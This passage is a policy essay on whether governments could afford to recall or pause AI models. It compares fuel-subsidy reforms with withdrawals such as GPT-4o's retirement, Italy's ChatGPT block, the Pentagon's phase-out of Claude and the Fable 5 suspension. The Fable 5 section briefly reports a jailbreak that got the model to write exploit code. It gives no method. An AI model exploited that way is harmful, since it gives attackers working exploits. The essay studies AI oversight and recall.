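Before withdrawing a subsidy, a government can offer people a substitute instead of cash. From 2007 the Indonesian government moved households from kerosene to bottled gas, which was cleaner and cheaper to subsidise, and phased out the kerosene subsidy as they switched. Beaton and Lontoh, in *Lessons Learned from Indonesia's Attempts to Reform Fossil-Fuel Subsidies*, judge that the programme appears to have met its aims. But it also made households dependent on subsidised gas. About 84% of them now cook with the small subsidised cylinders, and the government has struggled to limit that subsidy too. A hospital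 that replaces a recalled AI model with another one may end up just as dependent on the replacement.

In early 2025, Indonesia's energy ministry tried to stop unofficial sellers from handling the gas cylinders. These sellers supplied the vast majority of the gas, and the state oil company's official outlets could not take over (Gobel and McCaffrie 2026, *Redirecting Our Energy*). Shortages and protests followed, and the government gave up within weeks. The official price of gas had not changed, but people were angry that they couldn't get it, which makes this the part of Indonesia's record that most resembles a service withdrawal.

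The government had taken more care in 2017, when it removed more than 18 million households from an electricity subsidy. It first checked recipients against a national welfare register. Some feared protests, but even pressure groups eventually supported the change.

### One step or several

Egypt raised fuel prices in several steps. Diesel went from 1.10 Egyptian pounds a litre to 6.75 between 2014 and 2019, in five increases of 23% to 64%. None of them brought down the government. Egypt also used food subsidies to soften the effect on living costs (Hamaizia and Moerenhout, 2022, *Five takeaways from a decade of energy subsidy reforms in MENA*).

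Egypt is weaker evidence for gradual reform than it looks, because its first step was large. The government had also severely restricted protest, so the lack of unrest does not show that people accepted the increases. Yemen raised fuel prices in the same month of 2014, and the protests there helped the Houthi movement take the capital. But Yemen was already in political chaos, so the pace of its reform can't explain the difference.

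Withdrawing subsidies slowly also gave costs time to rise. Egypt let its currency float in 2016, which made imported fuel more expensive. After five years of fuel price increases, it still had about $5 billion in oil subsidies.

The think tank CSIS Indonesia (2024) compared two ways of raising the price of cooking gas. Moving to a market price would add 4.02 percentage points to inflation in the first year, while gradual increases would add 0.233 points each year. At that rate, the gradual plan would take about 17 years to add as much. It is gentler at least partly because it postpones most of the price rise.

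### The theory on both sides

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled the choice Eastern European governments faced after communism. They found that gradual reforms may be easier to start when nobody knows how they will turn out, because people can try one part, see what happens and turn back before they have lost much.

Suppose that a reform has a 40% chance of working. Each voter gains 10 if it works and loses 10 if it fails, and nobody can undo it. Carried out all at once, it is worth

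$$0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 10 = -2$$

to each voter, so they reject it. Now suppose the government splits it into two stages. The first costs each voter 1 and reveals whether the whole reform will work. If it won't, going back costs another 2. The reform is now worth

$$0.4 \times (10 - 1) - 0.6 \times (1 + 2) = 1.8,$$

and voters accept it, although its chance of working is the same.

The gap between the stages also gives opponents time to organise. Suppose that even when the first stage goes well, they have a probability $q$ of blocking the second and forcing the government back, which leaves each voter 3 worse off. The value becomes

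$$0.4 \times \left[9(1-q) - 3q\right] - 1.8 = 1.8 - 4.8q.$$

If opponents have more than a 37.5% chance of blocking the second stage, voters do better not to start.

Martinelli and Tommasi (1997) go further in *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, arguing that when organised groups can veto a reform and the government can't bind itself to later steps, only a far-reaching reform has any chance of success. For example, truckers might have subsidised diesel and farmers subsidised fertiliser. Ending either subsidy costs the group that receives it 3, but lowers taxes enough for the other group to gain 5. If both subsidies end together, each group gains 2. If the diesel subsidy ends first, the farmers gain 5 and then veto the end of their own subsidy. The truckers expect this, so they veto the first step.

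If AI companies agreed to pause training one after another, the last could gain customers from the others before its turn came and have little reason to follow. The companies might find it easier to all stop on the same day.

Dewatripont and Roland's partial answer is to start with the steps that win support for the rest. A government might begin an AI reform by paying hospitals to test substitutes for the models they use. The hospitals would then have less to fear from a later recall, and the firms that ran the tests would want the work to continue.

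Their argument about learning applies less well to AI. A three-month training pause would show whether companies obeyed and how much it cost them, but probably not whether the pause had prevented a disaster. It could still reassure people who had expected a pause to be ruinous.

### Notice and hoarding

Gradual reform also gives people time to hoard goods before prices rise. Van Wijnbergen (1991) argues in *Should Price Reform Proceed Gradually or in a "Big Bang?"* that when sellers know prices will rise, they hold back goods to sell later. The shortages make the reform look like a failure before it has had time to work. Drivers can likewise fill up early, and expected price rises have led to fuel hoarding in Indonesia.

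The equivalent in AI would be a rush to train. If a government announced in January that large training runs must stop in July, a developer would have a strong incentive to start its largest run at once. Giving notice would help customers prepare, but it would also make the danger worse. The government could avoid this by applying the limit to new runs from the day of the announcement and giving notice only of changes to existing services. It would be harder to stop firms from stockpiling chips before a cap on computing power, or from downloading an open model before its withdrawal.

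### Choosing the moment

Governments that raise prices often give way as an election approaches. Ghana increased fuel prices around the start of 2012, then reversed a fifth of the increase under pressure from unions, with a general election due that December. It cut subsidies drastically in 2014, when the next election was two years away. Indonesia cut prices in December 2008 and January 2009, shortly before campaigning in an election year. The wider evidence is less clear, since elections did not explain fuel tax and subsidy reforms across 157 countries.

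World oil prices affect timing too. Indonesia ended its petrol subsidy in January 2015, when oil was so cheap that the pump price still fell by 12%. This timing made the reform easy to begin, but it was harder to maintain once oil prices rose again. The government didn't let the pump price rise fully in line with them, and the state oil company, Pertamina, covered the gap of about $1 billion.

A lasting rule that made prices follow the world market automatically might have helped. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, points out that a country that fixes prices can change them only through a deliberate decision, which invites a backlash each time. Under an automatic rule, no minister has to announce the increase, though a government can still suspend the rule, as Indonesia did.

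The best time to retire an AI model is probably just after a good substitute becomes available, because customers lose least then. A developer planning a retirement can wait for that moment. A cap on computing power would hurt users less if it began while data centres had spare capacity. A government that has just learned a model is dangerous cannot wait for either condition.

### Months or hours

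How much of this advice a government can follow depends on how urgently it must act.

| Measure | Time available | What can happen after the announcement | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Often weeks or months | Talks with companies, explanation, staged limits | Some means of checking compliance |
| Planned retirement of a model | Usually weeks or months | Testing a substitute, moving customers in groups | A substitute that is nearly ready |
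| Recall after a dangerous flaw | Perhaps hours | Warnings and practical help | Legal power, a tested substitute, contact details, money |

A developer that plans a model's retirement can stop accepting new customers, run the old and new models side by side, and help people move. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o once without warning and once with notice. The developer also has to choose which customers to move first. Starting with the easiest gives it practice, but the customers left at the end all depend heavily on the old model and have had months to organise. It may be wiser to start helping these customers first and move them last.

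A slow reform can put a substitute in place before the old service is withdrawn, but an emergency recall leaves no time for this. Suppose a hospital needs six weeks to check that a second model can safely summarise its patients' records. If it starts when the recall begins, it has to manage without either model for six weeks, but if it did the checks a year earlier, it might switch in an afternoon. The hospital therefore has to prepare the substitute before anyone knows that a recall is coming, and rules on fallbacks are one way to make sure that it does.

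A recall can sometimes proceed in stages. If the flaw affects only a model's ability to act on its own, the provider could switch off its agents first and leave the chatbot running. But if attackers can take over the whole model, the provider would have to stop everything.

The preparations need testing as well. In 2019, Indonesia tested a digital system for delivering gas and electricity subsidies to 14,193 households in seven places. Gobel and McCaffrie call the trial a success because 82% of households registered and 80% of those completed a purchase, but this means about a third of all the households did not complete one. In Tomohon, where the local government was closely involved, 96% of registered households completed a purchase, compared with 56% in Bogor. If a third of clinics failed to reach their substitute model during a recall, many patients would notice. A rehearsal would at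 least identify those clinics in advance.

Preparations can fail if they are rushed. India introduced its 2013 scheme for cooking-gas payments, which was later suspended, in six phases, but people still complained about the speed of the roll-out and about having to supply an identity number.

Pausing an AI service is also harder to explain in an emergency. Before raising petrol prices, a government can spend months telling the public why petrol is too cheap. But if a government explains exactly how a model can help an attacker, it may assist attackers who still have a copy. It would have to ask people to trust it instead, and Hoy and colleagues found that people who distrusted their government were more likely to strongly oppose price rises of any size.

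### After an accident

An accident could help build support for withdrawing AI services. Hamaizia and Moerenhout find that governments in the Middle East and North Africa reformed energy prices only when their finances were under heavy pressure. Oil importers acted when oil was expensive, and exporters when it was cheap. Crises also drove most of Indonesia's reforms. But Gobel and McCaffrie think that crises tend to produce temporary or flawed measures, and that calm periods offer a better chance of lasting reform. Both claims could be true if governments rarely reform until a crisis forces them to, and the reforms they make then are often temporary or flawed.

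A financial crisis is an imperfect comparison for an AI accident, though, because it makes people poorer just as prices rise. An AI accident might leave most people's incomes unchanged and make them afraid of the service the government wants to stop. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. In late 2010, Germany decided to keep its reactors running longer. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022.

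Support for Germany's nuclear phase-out faded when energy became scarce. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three reactors run for a few more months. When they closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the decision was wrong.

Dependence affects how long such an opening lasts. Suppose that just after an accident, the average voter would pay $40 a month to keep an AI service switched off, and that this amount halves every three months as the fear wears off. If going without the service costs that voter $c$ a month, they will support the ban for

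$$T = 3 \log_2 \frac{40}{c} \text{ months.}$$

In this invented example, support for the ban lasts six months if the cost is $10, but only three if greater dependence has raised it to $20. A substitute that cuts the cost to $5 extends support to nine months. The cost might also fall as people got used to doing without the service, in which case a ban that survived its first few months could last much longer.

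Polls before and after the Hugging Face attack suggest that some accidents may barely change public opinion. Few people had lost anything they used. But OpenAI paused some of its own training, so an incident may make a company willing to stop even when it has little effect on voters.

Germany's decision lasted twelve years partly because a closed reactor is hard to reopen. A provider that has kept a copy of a recalled model could switch it back on within hours. This makes a recall less risky to try, as Dewatripont and Roland would expect, but a government could also easily give in once people began to miss the service.

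## What happened when AI models were withdrawn

Governments and companies have withdrawn AI models several times since 2023. The cases differ in who gave the order, how long people had used the model, what they could use instead, who objected, and whether the decision was reversed.

### Three days of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations, to help them find and fix software flaws. On the evening of 12 June both versions became unavailable to all customers.

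The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either version to any foreign national. American export rules count access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both versions for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

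These events had begun when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials before the shutdown, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so even a company with a large stake in a model may not defend it.

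### A disputed reason

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without describing the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

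They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If that is right, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere after the recall. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, also thought the response was out of proportion, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

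Officials also had a broader worry about Mythos's capabilities, which one told Axios had passed a level no other model had reached. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said another part of the department handled such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

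### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept running. They included Opus 4.8, which had come out only two weeks earlier (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Most customers could therefore fall back on a model they had been using the week before.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used public records from GitHub, a website for sharing code, to measure how the loss affected developers. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 for at least one pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) during the model's first three days with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

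| Period in 2026 | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, June | 82.3% |
| Fable 5 suspended | 0.9% |
| Fable 5 available again, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, about three-quarters of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. Hua then looked at how often projects merged, or accepted, a pull request within seven days. Let $G$ be the difference in this merge rate between the Fable 5 users and the comparison group, after adjusting for the particular developer and day. The estimated effect of having Fable 5 is

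$$\frac{G_{\text{June}} + G_{\text{July}}}{2} - G_{\text{suspension}},$$

which came to 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The 297 developers also didn't slow down. Each opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned.

The merge rate is a crude measure, though. These developers already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a developer was satisfied with the code, but not how good it was or how many hours it took. Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. The difference should have been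 about zero, but the estimate was −2.6 points. That could easily be chance, although it is larger than the effect Hua was trying to detect.

Still, these results suggest the loss was not serious, since the programmers had used the model for only three days and were able to go back to its predecessor and keep working. A hospital might not be able to do the same after using a model for three years.

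The 26.9% may understate how much developers had missed Fable 5, because the model came back with restrictions. Anthropic had added a stricter filter that passed some routine coding requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would soon have to pay extra for it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about these limits and about blocked questions on basic biology. Some developers may also have stayed with Opus 4.8 out of habit.

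### Who objected

The most organised objection came from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, wrote an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, it went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Their main fear was that punishing companies for models that could find software flaws would set a precedent, and that companies might then remove an ability defenders need while Chinese developers and hackers kept theirs.

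This argument was only partly about dependence. Defenders already relied on AI to find flaws, but few could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. The defenders were protecting the models they expected to have later, much as investors do when they oppose a training pause.

Foreign governments had a different complaint, that the United States could cut off their access. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. If Europe builds it, a later American recall would disrupt European users less,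 but American officials would have less control over which models are in use.

### The terms of return

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July.

Anthropic gave a lot in return. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter listed commitments to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic trained the new filter to block the jailbreak and says the filter does so in over 99% of cases. It also promised officials early access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for the government's own tests.

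Customers seem to have played little part in the decision to lift the restrictions. Lutnick attributed it to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic credited the new filter and its talks with the government. The timing doesn't suggest that the government backed down either, because an official had said on the first day that the lockdown might last a few weeks, and it lasted 18 days. The security leaders' letter could have made officials more eager to settle, but there is no public account of this.

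Anthropic had more reason to hurry. It had just filed to go public, and in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off at any time. So the recall put pressure on the developer as well as on the officials who had ordered it. Chatham House calls the outcome a U-turn. The government did reverse its policy, but it did not simply give in, because it gained new powers to inspect the next model.

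Officials also found a less contentious way to restrict a model. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released them widely in July. Other customers had to wait for the new models but kept the tools they already used. Sam Altman said only that the process wasn't "optimal".

### Claude at the Pentagon

The American military had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for much longer. The defence contractor Palantir began offering it to defence agencies in November 2024, and Anthropic signed its own contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025.

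The order to stop came from a dispute over permitted uses, not a fault in the models. The Pentagon wanted the right to use them for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. No American company had received that label before. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase out Claude.

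An internal memo in March relaxed the deadline. Units could ask to keep Claude longer if a critical mission depended on it, they had no workable alternative, and they had a plan to limit the risk. Transport unions won similar exemptions from fuel reforms, but this one was part of the plan from the start.

Many Claude users did not want to give it up. Reuters reported in March that military staff and contractors thought it better than the alternatives, and that some were in no hurry to comply. Replacing it could also take months, because software on military networks needs security approval and systems built around Claude had to be certified again with a different model.

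The phase-out overran the six months from the March orders, which ended in early September. The Pentagon did not state that its use of Claude had ended until October. Even during the phase-out, part of the department appears to have been increasing its use of Anthropic's models. Chatham House wrote in July that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, use Mythos in cyber operations.

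The military kept using AI throughout. OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks at the end of February, around the time of Trump's order. Staff lost a supplier they liked and had to rebuild some of their systems, but they could still use a model to summarise a report. The Pentagon case is therefore evidence about the disruption caused by switching suppliers, but offers little evidence about what would happen if the military had to do without AI.

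The Pentagon's experience probably understates the political cost of a similar order to civilians. A defence secretary can tell officers to stop using a product, and they can resist mainly by asking for exemptions and moving slowly. Hospitals and banks could sue, lobby and complain to the press. Even with that authority, a large budget and willing replacement suppliers, the Pentagon took more than seven months to leave one company, which is longer than a government could wait if it discovered a dangerous flaw in a widely used model.

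### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o twice, with opposite results. It launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", so users had no time to prepare. Thousands protested online. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. By 12 August every paying user had it, but free users did not. VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

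The return of GPT-4o is the clearest case in which users forced a reversal, and it took only a day. But OpenAI had reasons to listen that a government lacks. Subscribers could cancel, and the headline *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) suggests that some were doing so. OpenAI also had little reason to hold firm, since it had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and still had the model ready to run. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman telling reporters that the company had "learned a lesson" about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day.

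OpenAI tried again six months later, and this time it did not reverse its decision. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had given newer models a warmer personality in response to the earlier complaints.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 held, even though the protest was larger than the one that had persuaded the company to give way in August 2025. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement. So the volume of complaints is a poor guide to whether a withdrawal will last. The number of people affected, and what they could do about it, may matter more.

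OpenAI's own restrictions had helped to shrink the 0.1% share that it cited as a reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. Free users had been unable to choose the model since August, and from September ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model, whichever one the user had picked. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people.

OpenAI retired several other models on the same day as GPT-4o, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In its announcement, it gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o, presumably because it expected trouble only over that model.

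### What the protesters had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories applied. A post could fit several categories, and 59% fit none.

| Category | What the post expresses | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse tool perception | GPT-4o is more than a tool | 33.0% |
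| Companionship attribution | It is a companion | 22.5% |
| Parasocial bonding | A one-sided emotional bond | 21.9% |
| Personal relevance | It makes the user feel valued or understood | 9.6% |
| Social isolation mitigation | It eases loneliness | 7.4% |
| Productivity boost and task automation | It helps with work | 3.7% |
| Interpersonal substitution | It takes the place of other people | 1.8% |
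| Private life sharing | The user confides in it | 1.3% |
| Social life enhancement | It improves the user's social life | 0.1% |
| Over-reliance for decision-making | The user leaves decisions to it | 0.1% |

Lai describes two kinds of loss. About 13% of posts showed "instrumental dependency", or reliance on GPT-4o as a working tool, and about 27% showed "relational attachment", or an emotional bond with it. About 6% showed both.

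Lai's group totals don't quite match the categories listed under them. Relational attachment totals 402 posts, but one of its categories, reverse tool perception, has 489. Instrumental dependency totals 192, but its parasocial bonding category has 325. The totals make sense only if they leave out these two categories or count them in another group. In that case, most of the remaining instrumental posts are about personal relevance, which means feeling understood. Only 55 posts in the entire sample were in the category for help with work. Lai also quotes people whose businesses suffered, but the table suggests that the protest was mostly about a relationship.

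Attachment to a particular model can still be dependence. A user who had named their chatbot Rui wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, this person was probably worse off than if they had never started using it. GPT-5 could not replace Rui for them, however good it was at tasks like writing emails, and credit to spend on another model would not have helped.

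Users' lack of choice also seems to have shaped the protest. Among posts that complained of losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, though there were only 31 of these. Lai suggests that people resist a restriction more strongly when someone openly imposes it on them. If so, a government recall might provoke more anger than a company's product update, because a government order is imposed openly. On the other hand, OpenAI gave users no safety reason for removing GPT-4o, and a government would have one to offer.

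Wu found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. In about 28%, users objected that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

People who accepted the change had no reason to use the hashtag, so neither study can show how common these feelings were. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

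### Italy blocks ChatGPT

The first national interruption of a popular chatbot happened in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and refunding recent subscribers, so the shutdown was broader than the order, as it was with Fable 5.

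ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy's regulator issued its order against it. Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, but there were far fewer rivals than today. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing more about how it used data, giving Europeans a way to object, and adding an age check. The regulator had set these conditions two weeks earlier, so the service seems to have returned more because OpenAI met them than because the regulator gave in to public pressure.

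In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Over the same period, Google searches and traffic data showed more Italians using tools that get around censorship, such as virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country.

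These two findings are hard to separate. Programmers may have recovered because they remembered how to work without ChatGPT, or because they got around the block. Only the first would mean that they weren't dependent on ChatGPT, but either would have limited protest.

In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the effect of the block depended on experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after it. Experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, although Hua notes that their overall output did not change. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on poor answers from ChatGPT, while experts had learned which tasks to give it. The result can't be carried over to today, because models are now much better at programming than in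 2023 and many programmers give an AI agent a whole task.

### The school bans

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

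By then some students had been using chatbots for more than three years, and they can't comply with the bans by switching from one chatbot to another. Of these cases, the bans therefore come closest to withdrawing a whole kind of AI service after long use. But a district can block a website only on its own laptops and networks. Teachers can set work to be done by hand in class, but a student with a phone can still get a chatbot's help with homework in the evening.

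The bans were about three months old in early December, too new to show how well they work or whether they will last. The precedent is discouraging for their supporters. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, when the service was weeks old, and dropped the block that May. The schools chancellor then said the city had acted out of fear and overlooked what the technology could offer. Officials had changed their minds about its value, which can happen whether or not anyone has come to depend on it.

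Parents may make the new bans easier to sustain, since many of those Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed preferred that no student be allowed to use AI. But a ban that applies only at school may not reassure them much if they believe other children are using AI at home.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided | Time in use | What remained | Who objected | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
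| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data regulator; OpenAI blocked access | 4 months | Bing's chatbot; ways around the block | Some politicians | About 4 weeks, until OpenAI met conditions |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | 15 months | GPT-5 | Attached users, paying subscribers | No; back for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 21 months | Newer models with a warmer style | A larger online protest | Yes |
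| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | President and Pentagon | At least 7 months before the order | Other companies' models | Anthropic, military users | Yes, but late |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department; Anthropic cut off all users | 3 days | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Anthropic, security experts, allies | 18 days, until Anthropic agreed to terms |
| AI in New York and Los Angeles schools, 2026 | School districts | Up to 3 years or more | Work without AI; chatbots at home | Too early to say | Too early to say |

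It is hard to tell from this table how much dependence matters, because length of use and the quality of the substitute tend to vary together. When a model is three days old, its customers' previous set-up still works and they remember how to use it. After a year or more, people have fitted their habits and software to the model, and the substitute is usually a newer model that behaves differently. Fable 5's users lost little, but it is impossible to say whether that was because they had used it so briefly or because Opus 4.8 was such a good substitute.

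The two removals of GPT-4o come closest to a controlled comparison because they involved the same company and model. People had used GPT-4o for longer by the second removal, but only the second removal lasted. This suggests that time in use alone doesn't decide the outcome. But OpenAI also handled the second removal differently. It gave two weeks' notice, improved the substitute and waited until few people chose the old model. Any of these changes could explain why the second removal lasted, and so could the departure of the users who cared most.

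The companies' own decisions are also weaker evidence about governments than they seem. OpenAI's August decision was easy to try because it was easy to undo, as the theory of gradual reform would predict. Where a government or regulator gave the order, there is no clear evidence that it backed down because users wanted their model back. The nearest example is TikTok, which is not an AI service. Italy and the Commerce Department both restored access after the developer accepted conditions, and the Pentagon took longer than it had planned.

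The list also over-represents dramatic cases. AI companies regularly retire old models, and most retirements draw so little complaint that nobody studies them. As with fuel price rises, the cases that make the news suggest more trouble than is typical.

These cases do not show, though, that a government could switch off AI as easily as it switched off Fable 5, because none of them involved a society that depended on AI losing all of it. Italy blocked ChatGPT nationwide, but Italians had managed without it four months earlier. The Pentagon had come to rely on Claude, but replaced it with another AI. The school bans apply to children, who can still use chatbots at home.

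## Ways to keep a later pause affordable

Governments, developers and customers can prepare for a recall years before one is needed, though the preparations require some sacrifice now. Adopting a cheap AI service can lead, through several steps, to a government backing down from a recall, and each preparation makes a different step less likely.

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams gave an early account of how developers should prepare for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They based their approach on that of computer security teams, which prepare, monitor, act, and then repair the damage and learn from it. They also warned that corrections would get harder as more people used a model, and used it for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before much could depend on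 either. Fable 5 was also three days old when it went offline.

A full shutdown is the most drastic of the five kinds of correction that O'Brien and colleagues list. A developer can also block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature or forbid a particular use. In one of their scenarios, a developer allows more prompts per hour and people then use its model to destabilise a small country's government. The developer brings back the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, so the customers who would suffer most from the limit are not affected.

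Narrow corrections like this can fail when attackers are skilled. In a second scenario, the developer considers keeping approved customers connected but decides not to, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Developers also can't correct open models that people have already downloaded. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report, adds that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for when to act.

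Other measures need action from customers and governments as well:

| Measure | What it weakens | Who must act | Cost now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | The harm from losing a service | Customers, with developers' help | Standby contracts, tests and drills |
| Resilience rules | Firms' tendency to drop their alternatives | Legislators and regulators | Supervision and compliance |
| Regular work without AI | The loss of skill | Employers and professional bodies | Slower work |
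| Recall terms set in advance | Surprise, and disputes over who pays | Developers, customers, regulators | Harder negotiations, perhaps lower sales |
| Approvals that lapse | A government's reluctance to act | Legislators | Repeated reviews and uncertainty for investors |
| A pause limited to training | Users' reasons to oppose it | Governments | Later access to better models |

### Fallbacks

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree on a backup wherever an interruption could do serious harm, and that contracts require one. The backup could be an earlier model, ordinary software or people.

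An older model is usually the easiest substitute, but the developer has to keep it secure. A second provider protects a customer if the first goes bankrupt or a government restricts it. The customer has to keep testing the second provider's model, because an update to either model can make the two behave differently. A manual procedure doesn't depend on any AI company, but it needs staff who remember how to follow it.

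An untested plan may not work. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. The service had no adequate plan for recovering from a failure on that scale, and it needed about four months to restore its systems.

Some decisions may be better made without AI, even if a good fallback exists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could be safer to keep AI out of a decision to launch nuclear weapons than to rely on a backup.

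### Thirty days without a model

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 refund claims a day and checks them with an AI model. The government recalls the model for 30 days. All the figures here are invented:

- With the model, the office can process up to 12,000 claims a day.
- With no fallback, staff can process 2,000 a day by hand.
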